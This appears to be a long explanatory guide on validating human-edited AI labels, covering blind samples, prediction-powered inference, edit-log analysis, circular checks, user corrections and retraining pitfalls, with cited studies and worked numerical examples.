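The team should compare the two sets of labels item by item, because totals can match by accident. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had Zephyr, a small language model, label 500 tweets for hate speech. It labelled 43.0% of them hateful, exactly the true share. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. The totals matched because these errors, about 68 in each direction, cancelled out.

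Independent labels contain mistakes too. If two people label each blind item separately, their rate of disagreement gives a baseline. Suppose they disagree on 10% of items. If the edited labels also differ from each person's labels on about 10%, they match an independent person's labels about as well as another person's would. If the edited labels differ on 20%, someone should settle the conflicts without knowing which labels were edited.

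Reference labels that share a detector's errors can make its suggestions look more helpful than they are. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once alone and once with a deliberately imperfect detector. The two sessions were at least four weeks apart and in random order. The detector was trained on labels from a public repository, and the first set of reference labels came from the same repository. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the images without seeing any earlier labels.

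| Reference labels | Students alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Repository (50 images) | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| Independent panel (27 clear images) | 78.4% | 80.8% |

Only the first gain was statistically significant. The panel found the other 23 images indeterminate, and most of the apparent benefit had come from them.

The detector may still have helped, despite the second result. Dropping nearly half the images makes a real gain harder to detect, and the panel members often disagreed before they discussed the images (kappa was 0.38 on whether disease was present). Accuracy on the 27 images is also a weak measure, because calling every knee diseased would have scored 77.8%. Still, a team that relied on the repository labels would have been far too confident that the AI helped.

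### Correcting a total

A blind sample can correct a figure calculated from the whole dataset. Suppose the edited labels mark 22% of all posts as hateful. In the blind sample, they mark 23% of posts as hateful, but the independent labels mark only 18% of the same posts as hateful. The edited labels put the share 5 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole dataset is 22 − 5 = 17%.

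The edited labels are 23% positive in the sample and 22% positive overall, so the sample happened to contain slightly more positives than the full dataset. The answer is therefore not simply 18%.

This method is *prediction-powered inference*, which Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, credit to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for labels from a language model. For edited labels, it becomes

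corrected share = p − (1/m) × Σ(edited label − independent label)

where *p* is the share of all edited labels that are positive, *m* is the size of the blind sample, and the sum runs over that sample. Each label counts as 1 if it is positive and 0 if not.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, warn that ignoring errors in AI labels can substantially bias later analysis even when the labels are more than 90% accurate. Suppose 5% of items are truly positive, and the AI misses a tenth of these and wrongly labels 8% of the rest as positive. About 92% of the labels are right, but 12% are positive, more than twice the true share. Egami and Shin propose combining several imperfect AI measurements when human reference labels are too expensive. Without human labels, the team can't check the assumption this method requires, so even a few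 hundred independent human labels are a more direct safeguard.

The precision of the corrected figure depends on how often the edited and independent labels disagree. Its variance is roughly

p(1 − p)/n + (variance of the differences)/m

where *n* is the number of edited labels. With 10,000 edited labels and a blind sample of 500, the example gives these results:

| Method | Disagreements in the sample | Estimate | 95% margin |
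|---|---|---|---|
| Independent labels alone | – | 18% | ±3.4 points |
| Corrected total, good edited labels | 35 | 17% | ±2.4 points |
| Corrected total, poor edited labels | 105 | 17% | ±4.1 points |

With good edited labels, the 500 independent labels are worth nearly 1,000. With poor ones, the team would do better to ignore the edited labels. Angelopoulos (2023), in *PPI++*, fixes this with a setting, λ, that controls how much weight the edited labels get. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the method to evaluating AI output, writes it as

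λ × (average edited label outside the sample) + (average in the sample of independent label − λ × edited label)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 uses the independent labels alone. At 0.5, the estimate in the example is about 17.5%. The software chooses λ from the data, and the resulting estimate is essentially never less precise than with λ at 0 or 1.

Song and colleagues set out the conditions for the original method. Applied to edited labels, they are:

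- **The blind sample is a random draw from the same dataset.** If the team samples some groups more heavily, it has to weight the results. Skipping hard items also breaks this condition. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the annotator called 126 of 450 items (28%) unclear, so the paper also gives bounds that count all of these as right or all as wrong.
- **The detector didn't train on the blind sample.** Otherwise it will look more accurate there than elsewhere, and the margin of error will be too small. If the same labels have to serve both purposes, Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a version designed for this.
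- **Every item has the information needed to produce its label.** A detector that reads the text of a post can't label posts whose text is missing.

The formula also assumes that the independent labels are correct. If the people who made them overlooked a tenth of the positives, the corrected total will be about a tenth too low.

A team that wants to check its results as labels come in needs a method that stays valid under repeated checks. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) proposes a related method that does this and tests it by estimating the share of misinformation in a set of news headlines. Using labels from three inexpensive language models, the method needed 616 human labels to get an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the best competing method. A simple random sample of about 380 human labels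 would give an interval that narrow without any model, but only if the team fixed the sample size in advance and checked the result once.

None of these methods corrects individual labels. That may not matter to a researcher who needs only the total to estimate how common hate speech is, but a hospital that learns its records still contain about 300 names has to find them.

### Reading the edit log

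The *edit rate* is the share of suggestions that reviewers change. With the detector's error rate *e*, the undercorrection rate *u* and the overcorrection rate *o*,

edit rate = e × (1 − u) + (1 − e) × o

A low edit rate can therefore mean that the detector is good or that the reviewers aren't paying attention. Suppose reviewers never spoil a right label:

| Detector's error rate | Wrong suggestions accepted | Edit rate | Errors left |
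|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4% | 1% |
| 20% | 80% | 4% | 16% |

Seeded errors distinguish the two cases, which can't be told apart from the log alone. The first group of reviewers accepts about 20% of the seeded errors, and the second accepts about 80%. A blind sample would also show the difference in the errors that remain after review.

Once the team has measured *u* and *o* with seeds, it can work backwards from the edit rate to the detector's error rate:

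e = (edit rate − o) ÷ (1 − o − u)

*Hard or Mislabeled?* uses this correction. Its annotator accepted 29% of known wrong labels and rejected no right ones, so every 10 rejections imply about 14 wrong labels. But the 29% comes from only 14 known wrong labels, and its 95% interval runs from 12% to 55%. The number of wrong labels per 10 rejections could therefore be anywhere from 11 to 22.

Reviewers' edit rates are comparable only if they get similar items, ideally assigned at random. If reviewers change 10% of labels on average, someone with typical habits would change between about 37 and 63 labels out of 500. A reviewer who changes only 20 is worth checking, but may be the best on the team if the others are changing correct labels to wrong ones. In the emissions experiment, people's attitudes to AI also affected how often they corrected it.

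Filtering out reviewers who give the same answer every time removes the most obvious cases but leaves most of the errors. When Beck and colleagues reran their analysis without the people who gave the same answer for all ten tables, their main findings didn't change. Time per item is also a weak signal, since it had almost no correlation with accuracy in their experiment.

More detailed records of behaviour may be more useful. In *Instrumenting the Crowd*, Rzeszotarski and Kittur used traces of how online crowdworkers did a task to predict their errors and the quality of their work. A team needs some work of known quality to build such a predictor, so it would still need seeds or independent labels.

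A falling edit rate during a shift could mean that reviewers are getting tired or that the items are getting easier. If the team spreads similar seeds evenly over the shift, it can check whether reviewers accept more of them towards the end.

The log has to keep the original suggestion, the final label, the reviewer and the version of the detector, or the team can't tell a change in the reviewers from a change in the software. The ICO also wants organisations to record the reason for each override, and to be able to review decisions again if one reviewer proves unreliable. A short menu of reasons is probably better than a text box, which could discourage people from rejecting suggestions.

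### When the check is circular

Scoring reviewers by how often they agree with a model can reward those who copy its answers over those who correct its mistakes. If the model is right on 80% of items, a reviewer who makes no mistakes agrees with it 80% of the time, while one who copies every answer agrees 100% of the time.

Software that searches for wrong labels can have a similar flaw. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of 400,000 labelled documents. Common error-finding methods train a model on the existing labels, then flag the labels that conflict with its predictions. This works if errors are rare, but in RVL-CDIP they were frequent and systematic because nobody had clearly defined the boundaries between categories. The model learned the same mistakes and reproduced them with high confidence, so the researchers needed people to establish the error rate.

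A collection of car advertisements released in November 2026 shows how a circular check can enter an otherwise careful project. For *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026), students matched phrases in the adverts to features in the manufacturer's catalogue, choosing from about 16 options per phrase. A Gemini model then did the same task. Kappa was 0.682 between the model and the students on 1,301 records, and 0.641 between students on the 108 tasks that more than one of them had done. Because the second sample was so small, the researchers concluded only that the model was as reliable as an additional annotator.

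The researchers then used the model to screen the students. They had decided in advance to flag anyone who agreed poorly with both the model and other students, but this rule flagged nobody because there was too little overlap between students. They instead removed two annotator accounts for poor agreement with the model alone, and replaced the labels on those accounts' 30 records with the model's.

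Agreement between the human labels and the model rose from 0.687 to 0.693. This had to happen, because the researchers had replaced conflicting human labels with the model's own. Agreement between students didn't change.

The removals were probably right. The researchers read every affected record and found that both accounts had misunderstood the task, for instance by linking "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel. The 30 records were also only about 0.6% of the total. It would have been safer to give those records to other students who couldn't see the model's answers. With a stricter cut-off and no manual check, the same procedure could gradually turn human labels into a copy of the model's.

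Ventirozos and colleagues excluded any advert with a replaced record from one of their tests. They trained a smaller model only on Gemini's labels and tested it on adverts labelled by people. Its F1 was 55.2%, compared with 68.4% on other adverts that Gemini had labelled. The two sets contained different adverts, so the source of the labels may not explain the whole gap. The human labels also contained errors, which accounted for roughly a third of the 60 disagreements that the researchers examined.

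They also asked models from two other companies to check 1,445 of Gemini's links. The models rejected 1.5% and 2.3%. These figures are encouraging, but different models can make the same mistakes, and the check didn't cover links that Gemini had missed.

Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) avoided the circularity in *BIASTRACE* by collecting human labels first. They wanted a language model to label patterns in other models' written reasoning, such as an unsupported assumption about a social group. Two people independently labelled 100 pieces of reasoning. The researchers used some of these labels to choose a model and its instructions, and kept the rest for a final test.

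The chosen model, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed well with people on four labels (kappa 0.64 to 0.84) and less well on two (0.30 to 0.46). The researchers dropped two other labels on which agreement was below 0.3. They then used the model to label about 251,000 pieces of reasoning, too many for people to label themselves.

The human labels came first, so the model could not influence them, and low agreement could count against the model. But the test was small. The paper reports 86 pieces of reasoning in it (and 21 in the first set, which brings the total to more than 100). If a pattern appears in a tenth of the 86, the test contains only about nine examples of it. A team would need people to label many more pieces before relying on the model's count of a rare pattern.

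## Corrections from ordinary users and their use in retraining

Ordinary users, unlike paid annotators, don't have to check every label. A team that adds an edit button to a product therefore can't control which labels people look at. The button may also change what people think of the detector. If the team retrains the detector on the edits, it also has to decide how to interpret the labels that nobody edited.

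### What an edit option does to trust

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus for accurate forecasts. Participants could use a statistical model that they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most had to choose once, at the start, between the model's forecasts and their own. The first study had 288 participants and the second had 816.

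| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model, first study | Chose the model, second study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |
| Up to 10 percentiles each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles each | – | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles each | – | 68% |

Two percentiles is small compared with an average error of 17.5. People seem to have cared more about having some say over the forecasts than about being able to fix them.

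These participants chose before seeing the model make any mistakes. In a third study, 818 people completed ten forecasts using a method the researchers assigned, then learned how large the errors were. People who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts were more satisfied than people who had to accept them. They were also more likely to rely on the model alone for the next ten forecasts (30%, against 12%). Part of that gap may arise because people who had to accept the model's forecasts made none of their own and never found out how badly they would have done.

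In the second round, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts without limit had an average error of 20.3 percentiles, compared with 17.9 for those who could adjust by up to 10 and 18.2 for those who used the model alone. People who ignored the model did worst, at 24.5.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, gave 280 people the same choice, using a model that predicted bike rentals. About 74% chose the model when they could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes, and 51% when they couldn't. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference.

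Asking people to correct a system's mistakes can reduce their trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had made the boxes themselves and put errors in 18 of the images. All participants judged whether each image was labeled correctly. About half also had to delete false boxes and draw missing ones, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from these corrections.

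In a study by Honeycutt and colleagues, people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than people who only judged images. This was true whether the system's accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same over three rounds. The effect was fairly small, explaining about 5% of the variation in trust. The researchers suggest that fixing an error takes effort and makes the error more memorable.

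Their follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), makes that result look less secure. It kept two of the original groups and added two new ones, for a total of 107 people. Those who corrected boxes had a more negative view of how the system had changed over time. Their trust and their estimates of its accuracy were not significantly lower, although the difference in estimates was borderline. The abstract nevertheless reports that both fell. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference to any of these measures.

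The follow-up also included two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, on a system that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some participants edited its list of the five words that had most influenced each answer, but this had no significant effect on trust. Honeycutt and colleagues argue that a misplaced box is a plain mistake, whereas choosing the most relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, so editing them feels more like shaping the system than correcting its errors. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the text and image experiments differed in other ways, including that only the text system gave reasons for its answers.

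Both sets of findings can be true because the comparisons are different. Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who could change the answers with people who couldn't. In the face experiment, everyone could report an error, and those who also had to correct it trusted the system less. People also can't see a forecast's error until the result is known, whereas they can see immediately that a box around a tree doesn't mark a face.

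An optional edit button is closer to what Dietvorst and colleagues offered, while a screen that makes users fix every error before they continue is closer to the face experiment. Letting people edit labels without requiring them to seems sensible, but neither team tested optional corrections to labels, and Honeycutt and colleagues name this as a question for further research.

### How often people edit what a machine wrote

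Some detailed records of editing in everyday work come from *AI scribes*, which listen to a conversation between a doctor and a patient and draft the clinical note. The doctor edits the draft and signs it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) followed 31 physicians in California who volunteered to use an AI scribe for two months in 2024.

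The physicians produced 7,545 notes, and the scribe's vendor supplied editing figures for 960 of them. Physicians left 15% of these notes unedited. The median note had 9% of its words changed, but the average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

An edit rate like this is a poor guide to the error rate. The physicians also rated 356 drafts and reported no fault in 68% of them, yet they edited 85% of the notes with editing data. The two samples differ, but the gap suggests that many edits were not corrections of errors. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* gives other reasons for editing, including billing rules, legal scrutiny and the conventions of a specialty.

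About 5% of the rated drafts contained an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. Taylor and colleagues did not compare the errors with the edits, so their figures don't show how many of these errors the physicians removed. *For the record*, a 2026 review, cites more direct evidence from notes produced by speech recognition, where human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

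A few people can supply much of the correction data. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), 175 clinicians (84.5%) edited moderately and 28 (13.5%) edited heavily. The heavy editors' average net change in clinical terms was more than seven times that of the moderate editors. If all the clinicians had written equal amounts, the 28 heavy editors would account for over half of the two groups' combined change. A detector trained on these edits would learn mostly from about one clinician in seven.

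In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, only 20 of the 63 doctors with access to a scribe used it, so the other 43 had nothing to edit. Those who used it added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero, although they deleted 2,274 words across all 248 notes. By contrast, clinicians in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) deleted 216,199 sentences across 62,811 sections of notes, inserted 165,939 and replaced 52,542. Replacements made up only 12% of those changes, so a log that recorded only replaced text would miss most of the edits.

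These rates are weak evidence of how often people fix captions, photo tags, species identifications or content labels, because a doctor is responsible for a note and has to sign it, while someone watching a video has no duty to correct a bad caption. Even for clinical notes, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes the research comparing real drafts with final versions as limited.

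A team that measures its correction rate needs to know which labels users saw, because the same number of edits can suggest that users are either indifferent or fairly diligent. Suppose an app assigns 100,000 labels, 5,000 of them wrong, and users make 200 edits, all of them correct. Users have changed 0.2% of the labels and fixed 4% of the errors. If they opened only a tenth of the labels, they saw about 500 errors and fixed 40% of those.

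### When silence counts as approval

Retraining on every label as it stands after users have had a chance to edit it can teach a detector its own mistakes. Suppose a photo app can't recognise foxes and labels them all as dogs. It has put the label "dog" on 10,000 photographs, of which 9,000 show dogs and 1,000 show foxes. Users correct one fox in ten and leave everything else alone. The team could build its training data in several ways:

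| Training data | Dogs | Foxes |
|---|---|---|
| All labels, with silence as approval | 9,000 labelled "dog" | 900 labelled "dog", 100 labelled "fox" |
| Corrected labels only | None | 100 labelled "fox" |
| 500 random photographs that people checked | 450 labelled "dog" | 50 labelled "fox" |

In the first row, nine out of ten foxes have the label "dog", apparently with a user's approval. A detector that gives similar photographs the label most of them already have will keep labeling foxes as dogs unless users correct more than half of the foxes.

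Retraining could even make the problem harder to find. If the old detector was 60% sure that a fox was a dog, retraining on these labels would push its confidence towards 90%. A system that sends only low-confidence labels to reviewers might then stop sending them the foxes labelled as dogs.

Training on the corrections alone causes the opposite problem. They contain 100 foxes and no dogs, so the detector may learn to label every similar animal a fox. The random sample avoids both problems if the people who check it make no mistakes. Adding the 100 corrections to the sample gives the detector more foxes to learn from, but it raises their share from 10% to 25%. The team would need to give those corrections less weight, or the detector may label too many animals as foxes.

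Users also correct some kinds of error more often than others, so real corrections are not a random tenth of the errors. Suppose users fix 60% of the foxes photographed in daylight and 2% of those photographed at night, because the night pictures are hard to make out. If silence counts as approval, the detector would learn to recognise foxes by day, but 98% of the night pictures would count as approval for calling a fox a dog. Users often can't judge or don't notice the cases in which the detector most needs correction.

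A product can require clearer evidence that a person has checked a label. *An adaptive annotation approach for biomedical entity and relation recognition* (Yimam, Biemann and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool for annotating medical texts in which suggestions appear in a separate pane and become labels only when the annotator clicks on them. Liu and colleagues built a de-identification application that trains only on files the annotator has marked "Complete". Someone can still approve a wrong label in either tool, but a label that nobody has looked at doesn't enter the training data.

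Users of consumer apps can't be expected to mark their photo albums complete, but an app can record whether a user corrected a label, confirmed it, opened it without acting or never saw it. Only corrections and confirmations should count as human labels. The app could occasionally ask a user to confirm a randomly chosen label, which would give the team some checked examples of labels that were already right.

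### Edits that a detector can't learn from

A correction can be right and still be bad training data. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters from an AI scribe in commercial use and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one edit that the model's input didn't support. The clinician might have added a recent lab result or something the patient said at another time. A model trained to produce such additions without seeing the evidence may learn to make up lab results.

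Real edited notes are private, so the researchers tested this on simulated edits. Three small language models drafted summaries of hospital stays using a public set of records covering 5,821 admissions. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the content and style of the summary a clinician had written for the same patient.

Training on all the edits brought the models' drafts closer to the clinicians' summaries but also increased unsupported content. When the researchers removed edits that were unsupported or reflected one clinician's preferences, the models kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the increase.

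The edits came from clinicians' summaries, and several of the tests rewarded similarity to such summaries, so some improvement was to be expected. Experienced nurse practitioners reviewed a sample of 25 simulated edits and found them all reasonable, but real clinicians may edit differently. The main warning doesn't depend on the simulation, because the unsupported edits also appeared in the commercial notes.

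A user who changes the label "woman" to "Ruth" is right, but a general photo detector can't work out her name from the picture. Training it on that edit could teach it to call other women Ruth. The edit should change the label in that user's album, and perhaps train a personal detector to recognise Ruth, but it shouldn't affect other users. A change from "dog" to "fox" could help train the general detector, because anyone can see from the picture that the animal is a fox.

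A user's correction is a candidate for retraining the shared detector if a second person, given only the detector's input, would make the same correction. A team can test this on a sample of each type of edit before deciding which types to use. Edits that reflect taste, such as changing "sofa" to "couch", should stay personal even when other people could make the same change.

### Systems that retrain as people work

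Yimam and colleagues tested how quickly a detector improves as it gets more labels. They trained it on growing portions of a collection of biology abstracts and scored it each time on the same separate set of sentences:

| Labelled sentences | F1 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.32 |
| 600 | 0.54 |
| 5,080 | 0.63 |
| 18,555 | 0.69 |

The first 560 additional sentences raised F1 by 22 points, and the next 18,000 or so raised it by 15. This is encouraging for small projects, but the experiment only simulated human correction, using the collection's existing reference labels. It also compared the detector only with the same detector trained on less text. Edited labels that still contained the detector's own errors would help less than these correct labels did.

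Medical experts who used the tool felt they worked much faster with suggestions. Yimam and colleagues did not time them, and the three- to fourfold speed-up they mention comes from their earlier work.

In another test, a medical expert relabelled 20 documents with the help of suggestions. In the "Entity" category, the expert's labels had an F1 of only 0.26 against the reference labels, compared with 0.55 for the machine's. This doesn't necessarily mean the expert was careless, since Yimam and colleagues considered the dataset's categories too coarse and the expert had added a new one for cells. But retraining on those edits would have moved the detector towards one person's definitions, which would suit a researcher with a private project but not a large group sharing the same labels.

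Liu and colleagues' application retrains its detector on real hospital notes. The first detector was trained on 400 notes and had an F1 of 0.943. After annotators completed 200 more, half of them with the detector's suggestions, the application trained a new detector on all 600, and F1 rose to 0.951.

That gain of less than one point is too small to be good evidence of learning. The two detectors were tested on different sets, with 551 and 718 identifying details, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Recall, which matters more for privacy, rose from 0.935 to 0.953, but chance could explain that too. For people's names, F1 fell slightly, from 0.958 to 0.950. The second test set may also have included notes that the annotator had labelled with the first detector's help.

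The medieval Latin parser described earlier learned from real corrections. The share of words corrected fell, but this may be partly because people checked less carefully.

### Protecting labels that many people share

If many people see the same label, one user's mistake affects everyone. A product can require several users to suggest the same change before it alters a shared label. Suppose 10 people see each of 10,000 labels, of which 9,500 are right. Each viewer has a 20% chance of correcting a wrong label and a 2% chance of proposing a mistaken change to a right one. If people act independently and all the mistaken changes to a label match, the results are:

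| Matching edits required | Right labels spoiled | Wrong labels left | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,738 | 54 | 1,792 |
| 2 | 154 | 188 | 342 |
| 3 | 8 | 339 | 347 |

Accepting every edit more than triples the original 500 errors, because any of 10 people can wrongly change a correct label. Requiring two matching edits removes about a third of the errors. Requiring three leaves about as many errors as two but introduces far fewer mistakes into correct labels, which may matter more to the people who see the labels.

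The rule works less well if people copy one another. A second viewer who sees "changed to wolf by another user" may agree without looking closely, so the product should hide each edit until enough people have made it. The rule also leaves rarely viewed items uncorrected, since a photograph with only one viewer cannot get two edits. A lone edit of this kind can go to a paid reviewer.

Requiring matching edits from several accounts doesn't stop a determined attacker, who can easily open more accounts. Limits on new accounts and on edits per day make this harder. The product should also account for who benefits from a change. A marketplace seller can supply useful evidence that a "prohibited" label is wrong, but edits from the seller or related accounts shouldn't remove the label without review.

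The team needs to limit how much each user contributes to the training data, even when users mean well. If one person makes 5,000 of 10,000 corrections, the detector will learn that person's habits, including any misunderstandings. Heavy users can still edit as many of their own labels as they like.

A team can also use the edit log described in the previous section to undo an attack. Liu and colleagues' application saves each tagging action with the annotator's name and the time. If the log also keeps the detector's original label, a team that discovers a malicious account can restore every label the account changed and retrain without its edits.

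### Testing the retrained detector

Users' impressions are a poor test of whether retraining worked. In the textbook experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues, people thought the system became more accurate, though its accuracy stayed at 80%. In the face experiments, many of those who believed the system was learning agreed that it had used their feedback correctly, though it had ignored all of it.

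The edited labels also make a poor test. In the fox example, the old detector agrees with 9,900 of the 10,000 labels after editing, so it appears to be 99% accurate. A perfect detector would label all 1,000 foxes correctly, but 900 of them still have the label "dog". It would agree with only 9,100 labels and score 91%, so a team that used this test would choose the old detector over it, even though the old one can't recognise foxes.

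Testing only on the labels that users corrected is just as misleading. The old detector got all of those wrong, so it scores zero, and almost any replacement looks like an improvement. If the corrections all changed "dog" to "fox", a new detector that called every dog a fox would score 100%.

The test set therefore needs to be a blind sample, like the one described in the previous section. For example, in *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition* (Chen, Lask and colleagues, 2017), two nurses labelled medical notes while the system retrained in the background. The researchers tested the detector on 4,085 separate sentences that already had reference labels, which the nurses' work could not change.

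Having the system pick the sentences it expected to learn most from had looked good in simulation. When the researchers tested this method with real people, it did not always beat random selection, because the chosen sentences took longer to label.

Both detectors should label the same test items, so that a difference in their scores can't come from a difference in the items. The team also needs enough examples of the labels users complain about. A random sample of 500 photographs from the fox example contains about 50 foxes, but if only one photograph in a thousand showed a fox, the sample would probably contain none. In that case, the team could add a random sample of animal photographs and report the detectors' scores on it separately.

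Liu and colleagues' application loads each retrained detector automatically. This is convenient when an annotator checks every suggestion, but developers of a product that shows labels directly to the public should compare the new detector with the old one before loading it.
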